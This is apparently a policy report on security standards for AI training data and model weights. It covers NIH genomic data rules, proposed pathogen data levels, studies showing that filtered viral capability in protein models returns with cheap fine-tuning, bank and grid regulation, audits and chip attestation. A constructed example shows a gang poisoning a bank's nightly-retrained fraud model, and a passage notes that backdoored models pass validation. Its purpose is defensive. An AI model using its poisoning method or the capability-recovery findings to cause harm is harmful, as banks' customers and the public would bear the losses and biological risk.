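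NIH refused universities' request for more time, according to the *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) from COGR, an association of research universities. But NIH agreed to treat an institution with gaps as compliant if it has done its best to implement the controls and has a plan for the rest. The University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025) records the same answer from an NIH webinar, along with a warning that misleading statements could lead to compliance action.

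This makes the attestation hard to interpret, because a university can sign it whether it has met every requirement or still has 40 to implement. CMMC gives defence contractors 180 days to close such gaps, while the NIH rule sets no limit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance proactively. For now, the main deterrent is the risk of legal action, such as the federal case that the sequencing company Illumina settled over its security claims.

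NIH is firmer about models than the Pentagon or the health department. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes a generative model built from controlled data, including its weights, as a "Data Derivative". Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they must give it up when the project closes, though they can apply for renewal. They may not paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

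The weights therefore get the same protection as the data, and nobody has to prove what the model memorised. The drawback is that a useful model may be lost when the project that produced it ends. The notice also names only generative models, so it may not cover a classifier that predicts disease risk, although membership inference works on classifiers too.

NIH meant this as an interim position. In May 2025, it asked for ideas on preventing leaks without holding back innovation in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). NIH does not appear to have issued the promised guidance by early December 2026.

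### How universities have coped

CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), from a coalition of academic computing centres, reports that more than half of the coalition's members upgraded a system they already had for HIPAA data, which was the cheapest option available. Others moved to a commercial cloud or paid to use another university's system. Building a new system on campus takes at least a year. A cloud is quicker to set up, but studies that CASC cites estimate that it costs three to eight times as much as a university's own machines for heavy computing. The extra cost matters most to groups that want to train models.

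CASC also cites a survey in which institutions with less than $100 million in research spending paid about $20,000 for IT, preparation and training, and larger ones paid about $213,000. New computing hardware would cost extra, and a fully isolated system could cost millions of dollars a year. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025), written for researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, calls the work "time consuming and expensive". The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) has urged NIH to avoid prescriptive security standards that burden poorer institutions.

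Some of the burden is avoidable. NIH refers to Revision 3 of SP 800-171 but accepts Revision 2, which the Pentagon uses. CASC would like agencies to agree on a single set of requirements.

This spending does not protect against dangerous virus models. In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader policy on controlled data, but it would apply only to human data (NIH, 2025). The proposal would also remove non-human genomes from NIH's genomic sharing policy. The comment period ended on 18 March 2026, according to NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), and NIH does not appear to have issued a final version.

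### Biosecurity data levels

The most developed proposal for pathogen data is *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026. It builds on an appeal by more than 100 researchers to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. A companion paper by many of the same people, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) and suggests security measures for each. No government appears to have adopted them.

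| Level | Data | Access | Security added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | Data on how animal viruses cross between species, persist or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Hardware login keys, hidden marks that help trace leaked copies |
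| BDL-3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use | Secure research environment, confidential computing, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Similar data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, from families that could cause a pandemic | Screening in advance | Full record of the data's history, facial recognition |

The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. The restrictions would apply only to new data, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

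Bloomfield and colleagues expect to restrict very little data. They write that BDL-0 holds the "vast majority" of biological data, and the host of Pannu's interview estimates that 1% would be restricted. That figure seems to refer to data linking a pathogen's genes to dangerous properties, which belong mostly in the upper levels. BDL-1 is much broader, since it could cover nearly every new sequence from an animal or plant virus.

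A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, with a right of appeal. Private laboratories would have to comply too, whereas many existing US research rules bind only institutions that take government money.

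The draft is not yet ready for an assessor to use. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older research rules for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated", but their definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They want the board to replace it with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Several of the security measures are also immature. Marks hidden in genetic data may not survive editing, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to keep data durably hidden from the researchers who work on them.

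### Does withholding data limit a model?

The levels depend on the assumption that a model can't do much with viruses if it has never trained on them. Developers have already acted on this assumption by leaving virus data out of two open models, Evo 2 for DNA and ESM3-open for proteins, and both performed poorly on virus tasks. *ViroBench* (2026), a comparison of 66 genetic models, found that the diversity of the training data mattered more than the size of the model. If so, a small group with the right data may not need a large computer, which is an argument for guarding the data.

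The best-controlled test appears in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions. They trained matching protein models with and without viral data, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One task was to rank mutations by their effect, scored by how well the ranking agreed with laboratory results (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

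Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score on viral proteins by 0.196 when the models were trained on the full data, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were left out. On all other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 either way. Withholding the data therefore removed most of the benefit of scale for viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, while some other viral families showed hardly any.

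The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data. This restored nearly all the lost ability, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much bigger models, but nobody has tested this.

Two earlier studies of Evo 2 found partial recovery. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on 110 viral genomes and asked it to identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. Evo 2 had never seen that virus, and it scored 0.59, where chance is 0.5 and a specialised tool scores 0.8. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, used under 30 hours of processor time to raise Evo 2's agreement with laboratory results on human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164.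 That is still low, but close to the score of a model whose developers had not filtered its data. They also found signs that Evo 2 had some of the relevant knowledge before any fine-tuning.

The more encouraging result for the proposed levels is that models' abilities did not spread far. Wei and colleagues saw only weak transfer from one group of viruses to more distant relatives. In Maiwald and colleagues' models, withholding data on some families had little effect on performance on the others, so a model seems to need data from the particular family. A rule that restricts the wrong families would therefore achieve little.

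The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) considers how broad such restrictions must be an open question. Maiwald and colleagues offer a partial answer. Withholding only viruses that infect humans removed 0.11% of the training entries, while withholding all viral proteins and their close relatives removed 4.8%. In a medium-sized model, the broader filter reduced performance on viruses only about 1.6 times as much as the narrower one. But the broader filter's advantage grew with model size, so a narrow rule might need to be widened later.

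All these experiments measured proxies for dangerous ability, and several of the researchers also helped write the BDL proposal. More importantly, the studies withheld genetic and protein sequences, which mostly belong in BDL-1, while the strictest controls apply to laboratory measurements of what a virus does. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of withholding those measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models do this well, protecting the measurements will matter less and the levels will need to be revised.

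### Requirements an assessor could check

Even so, the evidence supports requiring developers to keep an inventory of training data by level and to be able to show that the filter worked. An assessor could test the filter by planting harmless marked records in the incoming data and checking whether any reach the training set.

Model weights should be protected at the highest security level assigned to any of their training data. NIH in effect already requires this for human genomes. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar weights trained on the most hazardous data from leaving a secure research environment, but elsewhere they describe safety tests for models that do leave. A standard would have to either ban the release of these weights or allow it subject to safety tests, and a ban is easier to check.

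Filtering the training data should not count as sufficient proof that an open model is safe to release. The assessor should also check whether an outsider could obtain the excluded data. If the data can be downloaded for free, undoing the protection may cost about $80.

Pannu worries mainly about small groups and individuals as attackers, because a state could not easily shield its own population from a pandemic. This suggests RAND's SL3 rather than SL5, with particular attention to approved users who might copy data out.

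### Vaccines, public data and open models

Many biologists will object that the same data are useful for defence as well as attack. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI will continue to depend on large datasets, and Black and colleagues accept that making models less capable on viruses could hinder vaccine design. Proponents of managed access reply that legitimate researchers would keep supervised access to the data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that managed access would even help research, because US biological data are now held in separate, incompatible collections.

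That reply holds only if the service handling data requests works well. Bloomfield and colleagues want deadlines, appeals and public money for secure computing because, they report, NIH committees can take months over requests for human genetic data. The outbreak exemption is the hardest part to get right. In January 2020 a researcher in China published the new coronavirus's genome without asking the government, which allowed work on tests to begin. Requiring a board to meet first would have delayed that work. An automatic trigger, such as a declared health emergency, would be faster, but nobody could take the data back after its release.

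Another objection is that much of the data is already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall high-risk data once it reaches the open web. For that reason, the proposal would regulate only new data. Pannu adds that anonymous download is now the default, so even a small barrier would make a difference. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes more modestly that leaving data out of training slows or deters misuse but does not block it where the data is public and the model is open. The case for the levels therefore rests on controlling data that laboratories have yet to produce.

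Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it on their own computer, where no rule about secure environments applies. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that this person still needs the data, and that controlling the data would make it safer to release models openly. This is a good answer for unpublished measurements, but it fails for public sequences, where some other control is needed. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a companion scheme from NTI that would restrict the riskiest biological tools to approved users. The scheme could cover future models, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

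## What would a standard for banks and power grids require?

Banks hold secrets, but for both banks and power grids the first priority is to keep the service running with correct outputs. A virus laboratory can take its database offline for a week without endangering anyone, while a bank that can't process payments, or grid operators who can't see the state of their grid, face an emergency within minutes. Regulators in both industries already enforce cyber security rules, but they wrote most of them for systems that change only when someone changes them, not for models that retrain themselves every night.

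### What DORA requires of a European bank

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to 20 kinds of financial company, including banks, insurers and trading venues. It covers information and communication technology (ICT), which it defines broadly enough to include both a model on a bank's own servers and one the bank rents.

A bank must test every system behind its critical functions at least once a year. Regulators also select some companies for a harder test, at least every three years, in which testers use real attackers' methods against live systems. Suppliers that run part of a critical function must take part, and several banks can share one test of a common supplier. During the harder test, testers could also try to slip false records into a model's training data. They would have to remove the records afterwards, or the model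 would learn from them.

Banks report a major incident in an initial notification, an intermediate report, and a final report once they know the cause. A supplementary regulation requires the initial notification within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of it. An incident's severity depends on factors such as the number of clients affected, the downtime, the data lost and the cost. These factors suit an outage better than a model that has been slightly wrong for a month, because such a model has no downtime and the bank may not know which clients it affected.

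A bank must restore backups on systems physically and logically separate from the originals, and check the restored data. It must also rehearse its continuity plans every year, including a switch to reserve equipment.

### New York's Part 500 and the letter on AI

The New York State Department of Financial Services licenses banks, insurers and other financial companies. Its cyber security regulation, Part 500, dates from 2017. The department tightened it in 2023, and the last of the new requirements took effect in November 2025. Part 500 is more specific than DORA in places. It requires multi-factor login, encryption of customers' private information and a yearly penetration test, with some exemptions for small companies. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, and its most senior executive and head of security must sign a yearly statement on compliance.

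In October 2024 the department sent companies a letter that explained how its existing requirements apply to AI but added no new ones. Much of the letter concerns criminals who use AI, for instance to imitate a manager's voice and persuade staff to transfer money. The department also warns that AI products can gather large amounts of private information in one place. It advises companies to list the systems that use AI, ask suppliers about theirs, and watch for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract customers' data. This is sound advice against theft, but the letter gives banks no method for finding out whether someone has corrupted their training data.

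### A sound model and an untampered one

Banks also have a separate discipline, model risk management, for models that may simply be wrong. A 2011 Federal Reserve letter was the main American text on it for 15 years. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

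The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. These experts examine a model's design and data, usually before its first use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank then monitors the model for as long as it is in use.

The regulators state that the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers a fraud classifier but not a chatbot that answers customers. The consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that, as of July, the regulators planned to ask the public for information on both kinds of AI.

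Model risk management covers whether a model is sound, and security covers whether someone has tampered with it. A model can pass a check for one and fail a check for the other. For example, a credit model trained before a recession may produce bad advice even though no attacker has touched it, and a model with a backdoor can be accurate on every test a validator runs.

The two disciplines can also lead staff to opposite responses. When a model's accuracy drops, a validator will often suspect that customers have changed their habits and suggest retraining on recent data. If an attacker caused the drop with false records, retraining adds more of them to the training data. A standard could require banks to run a security check on recent data before retraining a model to fix an unexplained decline.

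### A constructed example: a fraud model that retrains every night

A hypothetical French bank uses one model to screen card payments in France and at a branch licensed in New York, so both DORA and Part 500 apply. The bank handles two million payments a day. Each night it trains the model on the last 90 days of payments, or 180 million. Customers and investigators confirm about 1,000 frauds a day, so the training set contains about 90,000. The software treats every other payment as genuine.

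An intruder steals an engineer's login and relabels 9,000 confirmed frauds at electronics shops as legitimate purchases. Before each training run, a program compares the fraud labels with the investigators' case files. It finds only 81,000 fraud labels for 90,000 confirmed frauds and stops the run. The bank keeps the previous night's model in service, restores the labels from a separate backup and uses the access log to trace the change to the engineer's account.

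The rules contributed a good deal to this outcome. Part 500 requires logs, access limits and multi-factor authentication, which might have kept the intruder out. DORA requires the bank to minimise the risk of corrupted data and to keep backups. But the bank caught the corruption by comparing labels, which neither text requires. If the intruder had altered the case files too, the bank would have depended on its validators. They test each night's model on a fixed set of old frauds and would have seen it miss more of the ones at electronics shops.

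In a second attack, a gang corrupts the training data without breaking into the bank's systems. It opens 500 accounts at the bank, and each makes four small evening purchases a day from online shops that the gang controls. After 60 days the gang has added 120,000 payments, less than 0.07% of the training data. Most of the money returns to the gang. Nobody disputes the payments, so the model learns that purchases like these are safe. The gang then makes one €45 purchase a day with each of 2,000 stolen card numbers, following the same pattern. If the first complaints arrive after ten days, the gang has taken €900,000 by then, and each night's training has added another 2,000 thefts labelled as genuine.

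Every control described for the first attack would miss this one. The payments were real and the bank recorded them correctly, so the labels match the case files and the access log contains nothing unusual. The validators' fixed set contains no frauds of this kind, so the model's score barely changes.

DORA's general duty to manage ICT risk arguably covers such an attack, but no specific requirement in DORA or Part 500 addresses it. The closest rule is the EU AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems resist data poisoning, but the Act's list of high-risk financial uses excludes fraud detection. The bank may not even have to report the attack. DORA defines an ICT incident as an event that compromises the security of a company's systems, and the gang used only its own accounts and the stolen cards. A wider definition for payment incidents might apply, but the bank could reasonably record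 the loss as ordinary card fraud.

Nightly retraining is also hard to fit under the rules on change. DORA requires changes to ICT systems to be "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". It mentions software, hardware, firmware, systems and security parameters, but not weights. If each new set of weights counts as a change, someone has to approve 365 a year and will soon stop looking closely. If it doesn't count, one of the bank's main defences against fraud changes every night outside the bank's normal controls.

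A standard could close much of this gap by requiring the bank to keep a frozen copy of the model from 90 days earlier. Both versions would score each day's payments, and reviewers would examine a sample of those that only the older one would have blocked. The older model was trained before the gang became active, so it would not have learned to approve the gang's pattern, and the stolen cards might show up as a cluster of such payments at a few shops. This check would fail if the older model would also approve those purchases.

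The bank could also wait 45 days before treating an undisputed payment as genuine, while adding confirmed frauds to the training data at once. The gang would then have to run its accounts for longer, and the thefts would not enter the training data as genuine payments within ten days. However, the model would adapt more slowly to honest customers' new habits and might block more of their purchases. An assessor could test either control by planting a similar pattern in a copy of the training data and seeing whether anyone notices.

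### Mandatory rules for the North American grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, known as NERC CIP, for the high-voltage grid and larger power stations. The standards are mandatory in the United States, where the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, and in much of Canada. They do not cover most local distribution lines.

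A utility first lists its control systems and rates each as high, medium or low impact. Equipment generally falls under the rules if its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The rules therefore cover a model that opens circuit breakers by itself but not one that forecasts tomorrow's demand. A model that advises an operator is harder to classify, since an operator in a hurry may act on a wrong recommendation within two minutes.

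For medium- and high-impact systems, the utility has to set up an electronic perimeter around the equipment, control physical access, and train and vet the people who can reach it. It also has to keep a record of approved configurations and review new security patches at least every 35 days. High-impact systems must be checked for unauthorised changes at the same interval. That suits a protective relay whose settings may stay the same for years, but a model that retrains daily could go through 35 versions between checks.

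These rules are hard to apply to cloud-hosted models because NERC defines the protected assets as programmable electronic devices, which a utility can list and physically secure. A cloud provider may move a model between servers several times a day. If the utility can't identify the server, it can't draw a perimeter around it, vet every technician who might service it, or produce its patch records. The provider's security may be better than the utility's, but the utility would have trouble proving compliance.

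Revised standards that took effect in January 2024 let utilities store protected information about their control systems with a cloud provider, as long as the utilities control who can access and use it. A utility could therefore train a model in the cloud on diagrams of its network, but it could not easily use the same cloud for live control. NERC opened a project on third-party cloud services in 2023, but no new standard appears to have taken effect.

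A good argument for keeping the restriction, at least for live control, is that a control room with its models on site can keep using them when its internet connection fails. A model that only advises on maintenance poses much less danger, so NERC could replace the list of devices for that use with requirements on who can alter the model and how long the utility must be able to work without it.

### Zones and conduits

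Many plants also follow IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Under IEC 62443, engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with the same security needs and connect the zones through controlled communication paths called conduits.

Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the attacker the zone should withstand, from careless staff to well-funded specialists in industrial systems. The standard abbreviates these levels to SL1 to SL4, which are easily confused with the levels in RAND's unrelated scale. A utility can set the level separately for seven kinds of requirement, including integrity, confidentiality and availability, so a zone that holds an alarm model could have level 3 for integrity and level 1 for confidentiality.

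For that alarm model, the utility might put sensors and controllers in one zone, a buffer server in another and the model in a third. One-way conduits would carry readings from the sensors to the buffer and then to the model. The model's output would go only to an operator's screen, with no conduit back to the controllers. An assessor could check this by trying to send a command from the model's server to a controller.

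A conduit restricts who can send data but does not ensure that the data are true. If someone tampers with a temperature sensor, its false readings still enter the training set through an approved path, much as the gang's purchases did at the bank.

### Human override and fallback

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most direct advice on models in power plants, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on 3 December 2025. CISA wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

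CISA and its partners say that people remain responsible for physical safety. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They are more comfortable with models that make recommendations, which engineers can put through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Where a model updates control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in.

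The agencies want operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the model. Plants should push data out to the model instead of giving it standing access to their network, which matches the one-way conduits described above.

The guidance identifies several weaknesses in human oversight. Staff who rely on a model may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, and a model in direct control can cause a problem that grows before anyone notices. False alarms also wear people down, and the agencies advise comparing them with how often real faults occur. For example, suppose a model checks 10,000 readings a day, of which ten indicate real faults. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other readings. The operator gets about 109 alerts, of which only about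 one in twelve is real, and after dismissing so many false alerts may well dismiss a real one.

A binding standard would need to specify how quickly a person must be able to take over. The agencies give no figures for this, so each operator chooses its own. The agencies also note that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office-type IT systems. A useful test would be a yearly drill, like the ones DORA requires of banks, in which the model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers. These are harder for operators to notice than a model that has stopped responding. An assessor would time how long operators take to distrust the model, and how long they then need to start running the plant without it.

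### The same few suppliers

A fallback is of little use if it depends on the same company as the system it replaces. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributes a third of ICT failures to third parties, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026), from the Czech news site První zprávy, reports that Denis Beau of the Bank of France links 60% of major reported incidents in France to outside suppliers. His figure includes indirect links, which may explain part of the difference. The same article mentions outages at Google Cloud in October and at Microsoft in November.

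The European Central Bank recommends that financial companies map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, as reported in Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers, are under similar pressure to spread their cloud contracts across more vendors, according to *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026).

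A second supplier helps only if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose two model providers are each down for nine hours a year. If their outages are independent, both should be down together for only about half a minute a year. But if both rent servers from the same cloud region, their outages could overlap for most of the nine hours. Switching is also harder with models than with stored files. A bank that fine-tuned a supplier's private model may be unable to take the weights with it, and will need to validate the replacement. DORA requires tested exit plans for critical functions, and a sensible test would run real work on the second model.

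For utilities, the problem is circular because data centres need electricity. After a large blackout, the data centre running the model that helps engineers restart the grid may have no power. Backup generators can supply it for a while, but any model that a restart plan relies on should be able to run at the utility's own site without an internet connection.

DORA goes further than the other rules because it lets EU supervisors oversee suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. To compile it, ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, and its two sister authorities first collected the registers in which financial companies record their technology contracts. The criteria include how many important companies depend on a supplier, even through subcontractors,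 and how hard that supplier would be to replace. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that the list has 19 companies. PwC Legal lists data centre operators such as Equinix alongside the large cloud providers, and RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* reports that designated suppliers pay yearly fees for their own oversight.

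OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 signalled that specialist AI companies could eventually join it, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) says the idea comes from the industry's growing dependence on outside technology.

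Each listed supplier has a lead overseer that can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, including faster patching. That last power may soon matter, because *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Outside the EU, the overseer can inspect a site only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control this gives regulators over American cloud providers.

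Even a willing supplier might dispute the overseer's right to examine the site where it trained a model. Under DORA, the overseer mainly examines services that support financial companies' critical functions, and its inspections outside the EU cover sites used to provide services in the EU. The servers that answer a bank's requests clearly qualify, but a separate cluster in Texas that produced the model's weights a year earlier may not.

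| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who has to follow it | Does it reach the supplier's training environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | In force | Financial companies; suppliers designated as critical | Perhaps, through contracts or direct oversight; no article on oversight mentions training |
| Part 500 | In force | Companies licensed by New York's financial regulator | No; the company has to vet its suppliers |
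| US model risk guidance | Issued in April, not enforceable | Banks, mainly the larger ones | No; the bank should understand the data behind a supplier's model |
| NERC CIP | In force | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | No; the utility has to manage supplier risk when it buys |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary | Whoever adopts it, including suppliers | Partly; one part covers the security of product development |
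| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Operators of critical infrastructure | No; it suggests questions to ask suppliers |

In most cases, then, the duty falls only on the customer, who has to pass it on to the supplier by contract. The main exception is IEC 62443, whose part 4-1 requires a product's maker to protect its development environment. But it was written for software, so a maker could protect its source code well and still train a model on data from an unknown source.

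The contract clauses that DORA requires for critical functions are a good starting point. They give a bank, its appointed auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier. The bank could specify that these rights cover the training cluster, the checkpoint store and the records of where training data came from. A small bank has little chance of getting such terms from a large AI developer, and a small utility has even less because no equivalent law supports its request. DORA already allows banks to pool penetration tests of a shared supplier. If banks also pooled audits of the supplier's training environment, the developer would face one audit instead of one per bank, and the banks could share the cost of an auditor who knows how to inspect a training run.

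## How can compliance be checked, and does it improve security?

An auditor with access to a supplier's training cluster still has to decide what evidence would show compliance. An organisation can sign a statement that it meets a standard, an outside assessor can inspect its systems, software can monitor them continuously, or testers can attack them. Each method misses problems that another might catch.

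A hospital group that fine-tunes an X-ray model might allow checkpoints only in an encrypted store, but an engineer in a hurry could still copy one to a personal folder.

| Evidence | What it produces | How the stray copy could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Own statement | A signed form | The manager who signs does not know about the copy |
| Outside audit | Findings from documents, interviews and a sample of disks | The disk is not in the sample, or the engineer makes the copy a week after the visit |
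| Continuous monitoring | Alerts and a running record | The folder is on a disk that the software does not scan |
| Simulated attack | An account of how far the testers got | The testers get in by another route and never look there |

Even an honest statement of compliance can be wrong. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) describes Marl International, a British lighting manufacturer that moved from a self-assessed security certificate to one that includes outside testing. Its IT manager said the testers found things "that weren't quite right", which the company then fixed.

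An audit's result depends on what it samples and when. If one of the hospital group's 200 disks holds a copy, an assessor who searches 20 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Timing matters even more when models change often. A yearly audit of the bank that retrains its fraud model every night would coincide with one version out of 365. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", which suit AI poorly because its models and data keep changing. They want every interaction with the data logged automatically, and continuous compliance results that outsiders can see.

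They also concede that the size and speed of AI data centres make monitoring harder, and that malicious firmware can run below the operating system, at a level many security tools do not monitor. The monitoring system therefore needs its own check. An assessor could put a harmless dummy checkpoint in a forbidden folder and time how long the alert takes. The logs should also go to a system that the cluster's administrators can't alter, since an intruder may be using an administrator's account.

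A simulated attack is the best test of whether the safeguards work together. Testers who steal a checkpoint prove that theft is possible, but a failed attempt shows only that one team couldn't do it in the time available. Five testers working for three weeks put in 15 person-weeks, while RAND's SL4 attacker has 100 people for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks. Testers also can't bribe a real employee, and few developers would let them poison a live training run.

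A hospital could reasonably rely on monitoring and a yearly audit that tests the monitoring. The defence contractor with the vehicle-recognition model would need simulated attacks as well, because it expects an intruder who studies its defences.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Monitoring software on a rented server reports only what the server's owner allows. Attestation gives the customer evidence signed by the server's chip. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the attester is the machine being checked, the verifier checks its evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. If the hospital group rented a protected server to run its model, the check would go roughly as follows.

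1. The chip maker builds a secret into each processor. The processor derives a signing key from it, and the maker issues a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. As the protected environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and settings it loads. This hash is the measurement, and changing a single line of code would change it.
3. The hospital's verifier sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
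4. The verifier checks the signature and certificate, then compares the measurement with a list of versions the hospital has approved.
5. If they match, the hospital's key service releases the key that decrypts the weights. Otherwise the server holds only encrypted files.

This check confirms the protection called confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts part of the server's memory and blocks the server owner's software from accessing it. If accelerators are used, the verifier also needs a report from each one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia's GPUs release their session keys only after the checks succeed. Data then travel encrypted between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) adds that access controls, not encryption, protect data inside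 the GPU's memory.

A valid report shows which program started, but not whether the program is safe. If the hospital approved software with a flaw that leaks patient images, that software would pass every time. The report also doesn't show whether someone poisoned the training data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved measurements and on trust in the chip maker.

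The report does not cover some equipment. Yin and Wang found that customers renting several linked B300 GPUs could not verify the software that controls the switches connecting the GPUs, or the routes that software had set.

Attestation can also raise false alarms. NVIDIA warns that some GPUs can fail it after a routine memory repair because older drivers do not recognise the change. A standard should specify who may override a failed check and what they must record. Otherwise, engineers who have seen several false alarms may start ignoring failed checks.

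Confidential computing can also hinder monitoring. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's profiling software stops tracing GPU work in protected mode to avoid leaking data. Security staff who use such traces to spot unusual activity would need another method.

A longer-term problem is that the cryptography is partly fixed in the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that operators may have to replace the chips if a cryptographic method becomes unsafe.

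### What the protection costs

Measured overheads vary greatly, depending mainly on the software and the type of workload. The first row below comes from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025). The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), the B300 figures from Yin and Wang, and the B200 figures from Asad and Grunseid.

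| Hardware | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPUs, 2025 | Training | 8.7 times as long on average; 3 times after tuning |
| One Nvidia H100 | Answering requests | 15% less output for a small model, 17.5% less for a larger one |
| Nvidia B300 | Answering requests | 13–27% less output before software fixes |
| Nvidia B200, one to eight GPUs | Answering requests | 1–3% when well configured; 30–40% with standard software |
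| Eight Nvidia B200s | Training | 10–13% |

The arithmetic is hardly affected. In Yin and Wang's test, a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from moving data and instructions between the processor and the GPU, and software can often reduce it by moving them less frequently or in larger batches. With a better loading program, Yin and Wang cut the time to load one large model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

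Yin and Wang's main results come from single runs. They work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai; both companies may have a commercial interest in reporting low performance losses. Wang and colleagues, at Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which differ from the table's figures because they divide by the protected machine's output and the table divides by the unprotected machine's. They also ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, switched off. A buyer should ask for the performance loss on the exact configuration that an assessor will examine.

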